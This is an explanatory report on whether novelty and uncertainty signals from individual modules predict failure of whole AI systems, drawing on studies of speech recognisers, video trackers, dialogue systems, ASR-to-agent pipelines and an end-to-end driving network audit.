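# Which module's uncertainty or out-of-distribution signal reveals the failure risk of a multi-module AI system

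## What a module's warning signal measures and what it is meant to predict

A multi-module AI system is a chain of parts in which each part works on the output of the one before it. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery drones, voice assistants and chatbots that look things up before they answer. Engineers have devised many signals that warn of trouble inside a single part, but such a signal may not predict whether the whole system is about to fail.

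A self-driving car can have a camera, a detector, a planner and brakes. The detector is a neural network that draws a box around each object in the camera's picture and attaches a label, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence. The planner uses the boxes to set a path and a speed, and the brakes slow the car to that speed. Each of these parts is a *module*, meaning it has its own input and output. In a chatbot, the modules may be a search engine and a language model. In an agent, which is a program that works through a task in many steps, a single step can be a module. The detector is *upstream* of the planner, nearer to the raw input, and the brakes are *downstream*, nearer to the final action.

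The *failure endpoint* is the exact event that counts as failure of the whole system. For the car, it might be a collision or an emergency stop on an empty road. If the detector mistakes a shadow for a child and the car brakes hard, the car has failed only under the second definition. *System risk* is the probability that the endpoint occurs, sometimes weighted by its severity.

A *monitor* is a rule that turns one or more signals into an alarm while the system runs. It has to work indirectly because a robot has no correct labels to check against once it is at work (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021, *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*). The alarm can trigger a handover to a human or to a less capable but safer system. Engineers can attach a monitor in several places, and the European aviation regulator's guidance distinguishes a model's input, its output and its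 internal picture of the situation (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, 2026).

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

A *distribution shift* is a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. Networks tend to perform worse after a shift, so it is useful to have an *out-of-distribution (OOD) score*, or novelty score, which measures how much an input differs from the training data.

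Distances between raw pictures mean little, so most methods compare *internal representations*, the vectors of numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. A standard recipe comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Run the training pictures through a trained classifier and record the vector just before the final layer. Compute the mean vector m of each class, and one covariance matrix S, shared by all classes, that describes how the vectors spread around their means. For a new picture with vector z, compute for every class

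D² = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)

and keep the smallest value. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. The matrix S⁻¹ makes a step count for little in a direction where the training vectors vary a lot, and for much where they hardly vary. If each class forms a Gaussian cloud, the distance tracks the negative logarithm of the probability density, so a large distance marks a vector that the training data make improbable.

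The Mahalanobis score can work well. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, it caught 90.9% of the foreign pictures, against 45.6% for the best earlier method, with both set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. But it depends on the network's features separating foreign pictures from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. They measured the score's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen foreign picture gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. It was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The network had never needed features that separate cats from dogs, and its features for dogs overlapped with those for cats.

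Density estimation fits a probability model to the training data and flags inputs to which the model assigns low probability. But an input is probably foreign when it is more likely under the foreign distribution than under the training distribution, and a model of the training data estimates only the second likelihood. When Li and colleagues deliberately made a density model of image features worse in steps, its out-of-distribution (OOD) detection steadily improved.

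### Signals of uncertainty

An *uncertainty signal* is a number that measures how uncertain a module's output is. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, motivate it with a fatal crash in May 2016, in which the perception system of an assisted-driving car mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They argue that the car might have made a better decision if the system had assigned high uncertainty to that output.

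The simplest such signal is the *entropy* of the output probabilities, H = −Σ p log p. With logarithms to base 2, a detector that splits its probability evenly between "pedestrian" and "cyclist" has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that puts 98% on "pedestrian" and 2% on "cyclist" has about 0.14 bits.

A second kind of warning signal is disagreement between predictions for the same input. Under Monte Carlo dropout, which Kendall and Gal use, one network processes the same image many times, each time with a random part of its weights switched off. A deep ensemble uses separate networks instead. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend five networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, and average their probabilities.

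One can also ask a language model how confident it is. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) request an answer from A to D and a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that it is right. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research, which found that such stated confidence can outperform the model's word probabilities but tends to be too high and changes with the wording of the prompt.

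All these numbers mix two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more training data would reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is inherent in the task. For example, a distant figure may cover so few pixels that no amount of training data would make it identifiable. Suppose every network in an ensemble gives a pedestrian a probability of 50%. The average prediction is 50%, and its entropy is 1 bit. If half of the networks are instead certain there is a pedestrian and half are certain there is none, the average and its entropy are the same, but all the entropy comes from disagreement. In general, the entropy of the average prediction equals the average entropy of the members' predictions plus a term for their disagreement. Researchers read the first term as aleatoric and the second as epistemic. Kendall and Gal stress that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot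 identify inputs unlike the training data, so the distinction looks important for a monitor.

In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that respected definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other on the divided ensemble above. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement, but close to zero if it means the number of models still possible, since only two remain. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they ranked the inputs in almost the same order. A signal labelled "epistemic" may therefore measure much the same thing as plain entropy.

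### Familiar or unfamiliar, success or failure

An OOD score measures how new an input is. The person responsible for the car wants to know whether it will crash. Novelty and failure can combine in four ways:

| | The car succeeds | The car fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar picture** | A pedestrian uses a crossing in clear daylight, and the car stops. | A pedestrian steps out between parked cars, in a street like thousands in the training data. The detector misses her and the car hits her. |
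| **Unfamiliar picture** | Snow falls for the first time since training. The detector still finds the car ahead, and the brakes work in time. | A lorry lies on its side across the lane. The detector has no label for it, and the car drives into it. |

The snowfall is a *benign shift*, meaning that the whole system handles it without failing. A novelty monitor raises a false alarm for the snowfall but raises no alarm for the pedestrian between the parked cars. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about robot arms, that not every OOD input leads to failure and that failures also occur on familiar inputs.

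*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested how much this matters for image classifiers. It simulated a perfect novelty detector, one that rejects every foreign picture and accepts every familiar one, and counted how many of the classifier's errors the detector would stop. When the foreign pictures showed new kinds of object, the detector still let through more than 7% of the errors in the median experiment. When the pictures were blurred, brightened or altered by an attacker, it let through more errors and rejected many correct answers. Better novelty detection cannot fix this, because the simulated detector was already perfect.

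The brightness test also shows that "unfamiliar" has no sharp boundary. The classifier was right on 93.7% of the original pictures, and its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. Someone has to decide how bright a picture must be to count as out-of-distribution. At a factor of 2, an alarm on every picture would wrongly predict a classifier error about four times out of five.

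A signal that is better at detecting novel inputs can be worse at detecting failures. In medical imaging, *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that scores based on internal features were better at spotting OOD inputs, but worse at spotting the network's mistakes, than scores based on its confidence. Li and colleagues found that confidence can also mislead. Ordinary photographs containing several objects made classifiers uncertain, and many OOD pictures got confident labels.

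*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) proposes reserving the term "OOD monitor" for checks on the input alone, such as the brightness of a runway photograph. An unusual internal vector can come from an unusual picture or from the network's unusual processing of an ordinary one, and the Mahalanobis score cannot distinguish the two. Under the paper's definition, most published OOD detectors, including the Mahalanobis score, are monitors of the model.

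### From the module to the whole system

Guérin and colleagues define failure as a wrong output from one network. In the car, a wrong box does not necessarily cause a collision, because the planner may not use it. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that OOD data should be judged by its effect on the system's final behavior.

They start by separating two ideas that the term "OOD" often conflates. Distribution shift describes populations of data, while what they call functional uncertainty concerns one model and the region where its individual predictions should be trusted. Functional uncertainty can be high without any shift, on rare inputs that the training set covered thinly. It also depends on how the rest of the system uses the model, because competence is relative to a task, such as landing a drone safely.

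Their example is a delivery drone with modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Suppose its detector misses two objects of kinds absent from training, an unusual bird far away and a tree close by. The two cases look alike in novelty and in detector error, but only the tree is likely to cause a collision. The consequence also depends on the drone's state, because at high speed a single missed detection can make an obstacle impossible to avoid. Assessing a model's uncertainty is therefore a first step but "not sufficient to monitor the performance of the overall robotics stack". Engineers also have to work out how the uncertainty propagates through the later modules.

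Standard tests treat inputs as independent draws, but a drone that flies at night with a detector trained on daylight gets one unfamiliar image after another. Scattered missed detections may be tolerable even when an unbroken run of them would be fatal. The drone's own behaviour can also move its inputs away from the training data. If engineers train its models of other aircraft on slow, careful flights and then let it fly aggressively, those models become dangerously inaccurate.

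The drone in this position paper is a hypothetical example, not an experiment. The paper's logic still seems hard to dispute, and there are measured cases of the gap, such as a speech recogniser whose first module detects noise but not error. The main difficulty is practical, because engineers can build an OOD score from the training data alone, but they need failures to test a signal against system failure. Sinha and colleagues themselves note that failures are extremely rare in a system reliable enough to deploy. Guérin and colleagues reply that checking a monitor against errors is easy with labelled data. That is true for a classifier tested on a fixed set of photographs, but testing a car requires complete drives, real or simulated.

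### How to tell whether a warning works

Suppose engineers run 1,000 simulated drives, of which 10 end in a collision. A monitor raises an alarm on 100 of the drives, including 5 of the 10 that end in a collision. Its *recall*, the share of failures it caught, is 50%. Its *precision*, the share of alarms followed by a failure, is 5%. Low recall makes the car less safe, and low precision reduces its availability because it keeps stopping unnecessarily.

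*AUROC* doesn't require choosing an alarm limit. Applied to failure, it is the probability that a randomly chosen failed drive has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. The monitor above, which gives only "alarm" or "no alarm", has an AUROC of about 0.70. If collisions became ten times rarer and nothing else changed, the AUROC would stay the same, but precision would fall to about half a percent. A monitor for a rare failure can therefore have a respectable AUROC and still raise too many false alarms to be useful.

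Some outcomes vary by degree, such as how close the car came to the pedestrian. For these, *rank correlation* compares the ranking of the drives by score with their ranking by outcome. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the boxes to which the detector gives 90%, nine in ten should be right. Calibration differs from accuracy and from the ability to tell failures from successes. A module that gives every output 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. A common summary is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. On four-choice questions, someone who guesses at random and always states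 25% scores 0.1875. Of the fifteen language models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, the best two scored 0.103, and five did worse than the guesser. The score depends on knowledge as well as calibration, since a model that knows more answers can safely state more extreme probabilities.

A signal's usefulness also depends on its lead time and incremental value. *Lead time* is the time between the alarm and the failure. Even an accurate alarm is useless if it comes too late for braking to prevent a collision. *Incremental value* is how much the signal improves the prediction of failure when added to the other available signals. For example, a detector's entropy may predict collisions quite well but add nothing to a prediction based on the planner's output.

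Someone must still set the alarm limit, usually with few failures to learn from. *Conformal* thresholds use only successful runs. With 99 successful drives, for example, the limit could be the 95th-lowest of the drives' highest scores. If the next successful drive takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the limit. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes FAIL-Detect, a method that applies this idea with a limit that changes during a run. The guarantee bounds false alarms but not missed failures, and it no longer holds when conditions change, even if the shift is benign.

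## Speech, tracking and dialogue systems with several modules

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran an early test on working software in *An Exploratory Study of AI System Risk Assessment*, whereas Sinha and colleagues had argued from a hypothetical drone. They corrupted the inputs to four open-source systems and recorded novelty and uncertainty scores inside individual modules. For the speech system, they also compared those scores with errors in the final output. The networks are now old, but the design is still useful because it compares two modules of one system on the same inputs.

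### Four systems with corrupted inputs

The speech system, SpeechBrain, has two modules. An *encoder* turns sound into a series of vectors, and a *decoder* then turns the vectors into text. Wang and colleagues ran four versions. The "English RNN" and "English Transformer" versions transcribe English audiobooks. They have the same encoder design, but the first uses a recurrent neural network as its decoder and the second uses a transformer. The "Italian RNN" and "Italian wav2vec" versions transcribe Italian recordings, both with a recurrent decoder. The first has the same encoder design as the English versions, and the second uses a network called wav2vec 2.0 as its encoder.

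The second system, ByteTrack, follows people through video. A detector draws boxes around them, and a tracker links the boxes from frame to frame. ConvLab-2 is a dialogue system for tasks such as booking a hotel. Its four modules interpret the user's sentence, track what the user wants, choose the next action and word the reply. The last system, from a competition held by the online school Udacity, steers a car. Three networks each predict a steering angle from the same pair of camera images, and the system averages the three angles.

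The experimenters made 15 corrupted versions of each dataset, using five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. For images, they used blur, noise, snow, lower contrast and pixelation. For audio, they used echo, distortion, background noise and changes in speed or pitch. For text, they swapped, removed or replaced letters, added common misspellings and wrote digits out as words.

The damage was often large. Speech researchers measure it by the *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% because there is no limit to how many extra words a decoder can add. Playing the audio at double speed raised the English Transformer version's word error rate from 3.5% to 98.1%. Heavy letter-swapping cut the best dialogue configuration's success rate from 70.5% to 3.2%.

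In the steering system, severe motion blur raised the error of one network by 60% and the errors of the other two by 332% and 281%. The averaged angle then had an error of 0.143, compared with 0.104 for the most robust network alone. The networks run side by side, so none is upstream of another. A good signal would show which network to leave out of the average.

Each neural module got two novelty scores, both computed from the layer just before its output. The scores were the Mahalanobis distance and kernel density estimation (KDE), which places a small bump of probability on every training vector and adds the bumps up.

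The two uncertainty scores came from Monte Carlo dropout, with ten dropout runs at a rate of 10%, giving outputs p₁ to p₁₀, and one normal run, giving p₀. With d for the distance between two outputs, and leaving aside a weighting factor, the scores are

VR = the average of d(pᵢ, pⱼ) over all pairs of dropout runs

VRO = the average of d(pᵢ, p₀) over the ten dropout runs

VR (variation ratio) measures how much the ten runs disagree with each other. VRO, where the O stands for the original prediction, measures how much they differ from the module's normal output. The comparison is based on overlap for boxes and on shared word sequences for sentences.

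### Detecting corruption

Wang and colleagues first tested whether the novelty scores rise when the input is corrupted. They describe their effect size as the probability that the score is higher on corrupted data than on clean data, so 0.5 is chance. In the English Transformer version, the effect size for the encoder's Mahalanobis score was 1.00 for all five kinds of mild corruption, while the effect size for the decoder's score was between 0.46 and 0.51. In ByteTrack, the effect size for the detector's KDE score was also 1.00 for every mild corruption. It never exceeded 0.49 for the KDE score of DeepSORT, the only tracker with its own neural network.

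From results like these, they conclude that novelty detection works better on the first module of a chain. Their explanation, which seems plausible, is that the first module takes in the corrupted data directly. But this tendency has large exceptions, and their own figures show that the choice of score matters about as much as the choice of module. With KDE, the decoder separated mild corruption from clean audio at 1.00 in all four speech versions and for all five corruptions. With the Mahalanobis distance, DeepSORT did clearly better than the detector on mild blur, low contrast and snow.

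The clips with the highest novelty scores also largely differed between the two speech modules, the encoder and the decoder. The top 1% of clips by encoder novelty and the top 1% by decoder novelty overlapped by at most 11.5% (3 of 26 clips), and in many conditions not at all. The top 10% overlapped by at most 36%, compared with about 10% for two unrelated rankings. Across all clips, the rank correlation between encoder and decoder novelty ranged from −0.47 to 0.57, depending on the version, the corruption and the score. Where it was negative, clips that were unusual for the encoder tended to be ordinary for the decoder. The two scores therefore don't both measure a single "novelty of the input".

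### Predicting errors in the transcript

An alarm on every corrupted clip is of little use when the corruption does no harm, as with the five mild corruptions for the English RNN version. Four of them lowered the word error rate, slightly or substantially, and the fifth left it almost unchanged. The encoder's Mahalanobis score still detected all five of these benign shifts, at 1.00 in each case.

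The same mild background noise lowered the English RNN version's word error rate from 21.2% to 16.4% but raised the English Transformer version's from 3.5% to 33.0%. The two versions have encoders of the same design, and the encoder's Mahalanobis score detected the noise perfectly in both. A monitor using that score would have raised the same alarm for a harmless change and for a ninefold rise in errors.

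To see whether the scores predict errors, Wang and colleagues computed Kendall's τ, a form of rank correlation. Take two clips and ask whether the one with the larger rise in the score also has the larger rise in word errors. τ is the share of pairs for which the answer is yes minus the share for which it is no. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.62 means that 81% of the pairs agree, and a τ of 0.04 means that 52% do. They used KDE for novelty and VRO for uncertainty. These are some of the results:

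| Version and corruption | Signal | τ at the encoder | τ at the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| English RNN, 1.5 times normal speed | Uncertainty | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| English RNN, severe background noise | Uncertainty | −0.01 | 0.51 |
| English RNN, severe background noise | Novelty | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| English Transformer, double speed | Novelty | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| English Transformer, mild background noise | Novelty | 0.38 | 0.62 |
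| Italian wav2vec, severe distortion | Uncertainty | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Italian RNN, double speed | Novelty | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The uncertainty results are the most consistent. In all 60 combinations of version and corruption, the decoder's uncertainty tracked word errors more closely than the encoder's did, though the correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.81. The encoder was therefore the poorer place to look for errors, even though novelty detection seemed to work best there. A planner in an end-to-end driving system shows a similar reversal.

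There are exceptions. In the English RNN version, neither module's novelty score correlated meaningfully with errors (τ between −0.04 and 0.09). In the Italian versions, the encoder's uncertainty was somewhat informative, with τ reaching 0.46 for wav2vec. For the decoder's novelty score, τ fell to about zero in the Italian RNN version under severe echo and double speed, when a user would most want a warning.

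In the English RNN version, the decoder's KDE score separated mildly corrupted audio from clean audio at 1.00 but gave almost no information about errors. I think these results differ because the two tests compare different things.

Detection compares corrupted clips with clean ones, so a score passes if corruption raises it by the same amount on every clip. That uniform increase doesn't help with prediction, which compares corrupted clips with each other.

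### How far the speech result carries

The result has several limits, some of which affect where to place a monitor. Wang and colleagues report correlations with final errors only for SpeechBrain, so the reversal comes from one of their four systems. They also correlate changes in the score and the error from a clean clip to its corrupted version, but a monitor in use has no clean version for comparison. The corruptions are synthetic, and each affects a whole dataset in the same way.

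The experiment cannot separate three possible explanations for the decoder's advantage over the encoder: it is downstream, it makes a prediction, or its output is what is being scored. The encoder produces vectors rather than a prediction, and its uncertainty is measured by how much those vectors change under dropout, which the paper itself lists as a possible weakness of the measurement. The decoder produces the transcript, which is the system's output, so its test compares the instability of a text with the errors in that same text. This is a much easier test than comparing a module's signal with an event several steps later.

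Later work on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, suggests that an encoder can hold information about failure. Whisper sometimes *hallucinates*, producing fluent text for audio that contains no speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) reported such text in 40.3% of about 301,000 runs on non-speech sounds. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that a linear boundary in the encoder's representations separates hallucination-related cases from others. The separation is better in deeper layers. By shifting the representations, they cut the large model's hallucination rate on non-speech audio from 86.9% to 27.3%.

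An early monitor is unusually well suited to detecting this failure, which is defined partly by a property of the input, the absence of speech. Still, this case is evidence against any general rule that encoders carry no information about errors. Wang and colleagues tried two ready-made novelty scores and two dropout scores. A probe trained on examples of the failure can pick out directions in the representation that a general distance measure does not emphasize.

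### Trackers that agree because they find nothing

In ByteTrack, the connections between the modules affected how closely the tracker's uncertainty followed the detector's. Two of the three trackers, Track and SORT, are ordinary software and work only from the detector's boxes. Their uncertainty tended to rise with the detector's. Under medium snow, the correlation between detector and tracker uncertainty (VRO) was 0.29 for Track, 0.27 for SORT and 0.03 for DeepSORT.

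DeepSORT also reads the image, to compare what people look like from frame to frame. Wang and colleagues suggest that this second input decouples its uncertainty from the detector's. They didn't test this explanation, for instance by removing the image input, and under severely reduced contrast the correlation for DeepSORT was 0.31, about as high as for SORT. Whatever the cause, an engineer who monitors only the detector will get some idea of the state of a tracker that depends on it alone, but usually very little about one that also reads the image.

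When loss of contrast went from medium to severe, DeepSORT's tracking accuracy fell from 0.717 to 0.259 (1 would mean no misses, false tracks or mix-ups). Yet VR, the score for disagreement among the ten dropout runs, almost never rose (effect size 0.01), because the tracker found nobody in many of the runs and empty outputs agree with each other.

VRO did better, with an effect size of 0.59. It compares the dropout runs with the normal output, so it still detects a difference when the normal run finds a few people and the dropout runs find none. But it detects no difference when the normal output is empty too. That case needs a separate check, such as an alarm when the number of tracked people suddenly drops to zero.

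Speech recognisers attach a confidence score to each word they write, so a word they leave out has no score. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann therefore had to exclude 7,489 missing words from their analysis in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025). In *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026), Peng, Ma and colleagues looked for missing words in an earlier module, the encoder. They trained a small network to read the encoder's output for each slice of sound and flag slices that contained speech but produced no text. The network caught 63% of the missing words when stretches of the audio had dropped out, but only 21% when there was echo. The earlier module is the right one to monitor for missing words, because evidence of the omission never reaches the later module.

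### Dialogue modules that keep a memory

In the dialogue system, the dropout scores worked only on the module that interprets the user's sentence. Wang and colleagues could not get useful uncertainty values from the module that tracks the user's wishes or the one that writes the reply, and they found no correlation between the modules' uncertainties. They attribute this to each module running many times in one conversation and to some modules keeping information from earlier turns. A misunderstanding in the second turn may then cause no harm until the system books the wrong night in the sixth, which makes the failure hard to match with a score taken at a single turn.

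Even the first module's uncertainty could miss failures. Writing some of the digits as words reduced the best configuration's success rate from 70.5% to 63.8%, although "two nights" is as clear to a person as "2 nights". The uncertainty of its language-understanding module hardly ever rose (effect size 0.06). Swapping letters, however, raised both uncertainty and failures. The signal was much more sensitive to text that looked damaged than to clean text in a form that the rest of the system handled badly.

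### Rejecting the riskiest clips

Wang and colleagues then used the scores to reject the transcripts of 1% of the clips and measured the word error rate on the rest. Some strategies used uncertainty or novelty alone, and others combined them. The best one rejected clips that ranked high on both, an idea also used in robot manipulation. Its largest reduction in word error rate was 37.9%, for the English RNN version with slightly slowed audio.

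That figure is less impressive than it looks. The test set has about 2,600 clips, so the strategy removed 26. If clips are roughly equal in length, those 26 must have contained about eight errors per spoken word for their removal to cut a 21.4% error rate by 37.9%. At most one error per spoken word can be a wrong or missing word, so the rest must be extra words, which suggests that the decoder got stuck and kept producing text. A rule that rejects transcripts far too long for their audio might have caught many of the same clips.

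Combining the two signals helped in some conditions. For the English RNN version with medium background noise, rejecting by novelty alone slightly raised the error rate, and rejecting by uncertainty alone lowered it by 2.4%. Requiring both lowered it by 20.2%. A signal that is useless alone can therefore still help when added to another, which a table of separate correlations would not show.

Under severe corruption the gains were often tiny. With severe background noise, the English Transformer version improved by only 0.16%. Its word error rate was 89.6%, so nearly every clip was bad, and removing 1% of clips with every word wrong would have improved the average by about 0.12%. Even a perfect monitor could have done little more by rejecting so few clips. Wang and colleagues take such results as a sign that the scores work less well on badly damaged data, which may be true, but the high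 error rate is enough to explain this case. The sensible response to so many errors would have been to stop transcribing.

The strategies used only the decoder's scores. The experiment shows that these scores can help, but not whether they help more than the encoder's scores would, or whether using both would help further.

### Confidence in newer speech recognisers

A speech recogniser is now often the first part of a longer chain. A voice assistant may pass the transcript to a language model, which answers a question or operates another program. The decoder, which was the last module in SpeechBrain, then comes before the language model. Evaluating its signals therefore means checking both whether they find wrong words and whether those words affect the language model's answer or action.

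Plain confidence scores do only moderately well on the first test. Kuhn and colleagues ran nine speech recognisers, including Whisper and the services of Amazon and Google, on 90 English recordings. The AUROC for telling wrong words from right ones lay between 0.68 and 0.87. The researchers chose the best alarm limit for each transcript after the fact, which makes the results look better than they would in use. Even so, only about half of the flagged words were wrong, and about half of the wrong words went unflagged. When 36 people corrected transcripts while listening, they removed 47% of the errors without highlighting and 48% when the program underlined low-confidence words, a difference well within chance.

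The main weakness is that a recogniser can be confidently wrong. Peng and colleagues compared an entropy-based confidence score with small detectors trained on the recogniser's internal representations, at the same false-alarm rate. On clean recordings of financial calls, entropy detected 24% of the wrong words and the trained detector 58%. On accented speech, entropy detected 13% and the trained detector 39%. Both sets of recordings were clear, but their words or pronunciation were unlike what the recogniser had learned. Entropy did better on one unfamiliar dataset, where it detected 75% of the wrong words and the trained detector 44%.

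Whisper's built-in checks have a similar problem. They use the average probability of the words, how repetitive the text is and the estimated chance that nobody spoke. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) trained a classifier on these three values to detect hallucinations, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 23.6% out of 100%. The values did not separate hallucinations from ordinary poor sound, and the study found the decoder's internal states more useful.

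Results on real recordings are similar to those on the artificial corruptions. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) used meetings and dinner parties recorded by both a distant microphone and one close to each speaker. It counted a word as a fixable error if the recogniser's output changed when it was given the close recording. The paper's detector uses three parts of the recogniser: the encoder, the part that models the preceding text, and the part that joins the two. With the alarm threshold set so that 70% of alarms were correct, the detector found 32.5% of the errors in one set of meetings, while entropy found 4.0%. The smallest gap was on a set of dinner parties, where entropy found slightly more errors than the detector (11.0% against 10.0%).

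This detector has a more practical target than most because Parashar and colleagues trained it on errors that better audio would fix, which the system can address by asking the speaker to repeat a word. Repetition doesn't help when the recogniser confuses two words that sound the same, because it will make the same mistake with clean audio. Targeted repetition lowered the word error rate by up to 24%.

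### When a wrong word becomes a wrong action

A wrong word in the transcript often has no effect on the language model's answer. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, used Whisper to transcribe 1,500 spoken Korean questions with increasing noise. They then gave four language models the transcripts and a passage containing the answer. With moderate noise, about 7% of the characters were wrong, and the models kept about 96% of their score with perfect transcripts. With extreme noise, half the characters were wrong, and the models kept about 67%. The losses were similar for weaker and stronger models, which suggests that a better language model cannot recover much of what the recogniser has lost.

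Some small transcription errors did a lot of harm. One transcript turned a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty into one about the calendar of the "first dynasty". That is a normal question, so the language model may have no reason to be uncertain about it, although the passage on the Qing dynasty offered a hint. The evidence that the word was doubtful is in the sound, which only the recogniser receives, so a downstream confidence score may be the wrong one to trust in such a case. Jung and Choi also warned the models that the transcript might contain errors. The same warning came with every question, so it gave no information about which word was wrong. It made almost no difference to the two larger models and lowered the scores of the smaller ones.

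The same kind of error in a command can trigger a wrong action. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives an example in which the recogniser transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the language model then chose both the wrong object and the wrong action.

In *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) measured which words matter most. They used 594 spoken requests to an agent that calls software tools, for example to set a thermostat to 22 degrees. A call counted as correct only if it had the right tool and values, and for some requests the correct response was to make no call. The agent was right 82.3% of the time with perfect transcripts, and 71.9% to 74.9% of the time with transcripts from three speech recognisers that got 6% to 8% of words wrong.

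They then changed transcripts by hand, one edit at a time, in 210 of the requests. Changing a minor word such as "the" lowered the agent's accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while changing a number lowered it by 21.9 points and changing a negation by 25.7. The recognisers' own mistakes followed the same pattern. The agent's action was wrong in 20 of the 42 cases with an error in a negation, and in 19 of the 201 with an error in a minor grammatical word. A confidence score that treats all words alike will flag many words that have little effect on the agent's action.

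The study also tested how well different descriptions of an edit predict a wrong action. Basic facts, such as the size of the edit relative to the sentence, gave an AUROC of 0.62. Adding two measures of the change in meaning raised it to 0.70, a marker for task-critical words raised it to 0.73, and the exact role of the word raised it to 0.78. The first score is low partly because every transcript had one edit and the amount of damage hardly varied. The gain from knowing the role is more informative, and most of the advantage remained when Wang, Su and Xiong applied the same predictor to a second language model.

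Their figures also show the most that any monitor of the recogniser could achieve. The agent failed on 149 of the 594 requests with Whisper's transcripts and on 105 with perfect transcripts. Detecting and correcting every wrong word would therefore have left about 70% of the failures, because they arose in the language model.

For the remaining 30%, the recogniser has the evidence that a word is doubtful, but the language model and its list of tools determine whether the word fills a slot that matters. An alarm could combine the two, so that the system asks the user to repeat a doubtful number but ignores a doubtful "the". Wang, Su and Xiong did not build such an alarm, and their predictor could not serve as one because it needs the correct transcript to identify which words are wrong.

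## Perception novelty and planner failure in end-to-end driving

In the speech system, the encoder's novelty score detected noise reliably but did not predict wrong words well. In a driving system, a camera image passes through more stages before it becomes a planned path, so there are more points at which an early signal can stop predicting failure. In September 2026, researchers published an audit of failure monitors for two driving networks, VAD and LaneSegNet. They read signals at several depths of each network and measured how well each signal predicted failure on recorded drives.

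### Two networks that start from camera images

An *end-to-end* driving network turns camera images into a path for the car. Engineers train its stages together, but each stage can still act as a module.

VAD, from 2023, is a network of this type. It extracts features from the images of several cameras and combines them into a *bird's-eye view*, a grid of numbers that describes the car's surroundings as if from above. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), such a grid puts cameras, lanes and objects into one spatial frame, which suits planning better than raw image features. VAD derives compact vectors for lanes and road users from the grid. A planning stage condenses the scene into 512 numbers, the *planning representation*, and a small final network turns these into six points that the car should reach over the next three seconds. A driving command,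 such as "turn left", selects one of several paths.

LaneSegNet stops at perception. It draws a map of the lanes around the car and plans nothing.

The audit counts a frame as a failure if VAD's planned points lie, on average, more than 2 metres from those of the human who drove the recorded route, or if VAD's planned path hits a road user that the human's path avoids. Of the 5,119 validation frames, 1,606 (31.37%) were failures.

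Most of these failures are not crashes. If the network plans to follow the human driver's exact path but just over 4 km/h slower, the average gap over the six points already exceeds 2 metres.

### From camera features to the planned path

The auditors computed the novelty scores by density estimation. They compressed each frame's features to 128 numbers and fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the training frames. The other monitors are small networks trained on frames labelled as failures or successes.

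| Signal | Trained on failures? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the front camera's features | No | 0.500 |
| Novelty of the bird's-eye view | No | 0.526 |
| Vehicle state and command | Yes | 0.753 |
| Planned path and command | Yes | 0.815 |
| Planning representation | Yes | 0.844 |
| Vehicle state, command and planned path | Yes | 0.900 |
| The same three plus the planning representation | Yes | 0.890 |

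The camera novelty score was exactly at chance in predicting planner failure, and the bird's-eye-view score was barely better. A car that stopped whenever its camera features looked unfamiliar would have been about as likely to interrupt a good plan as a bad one.

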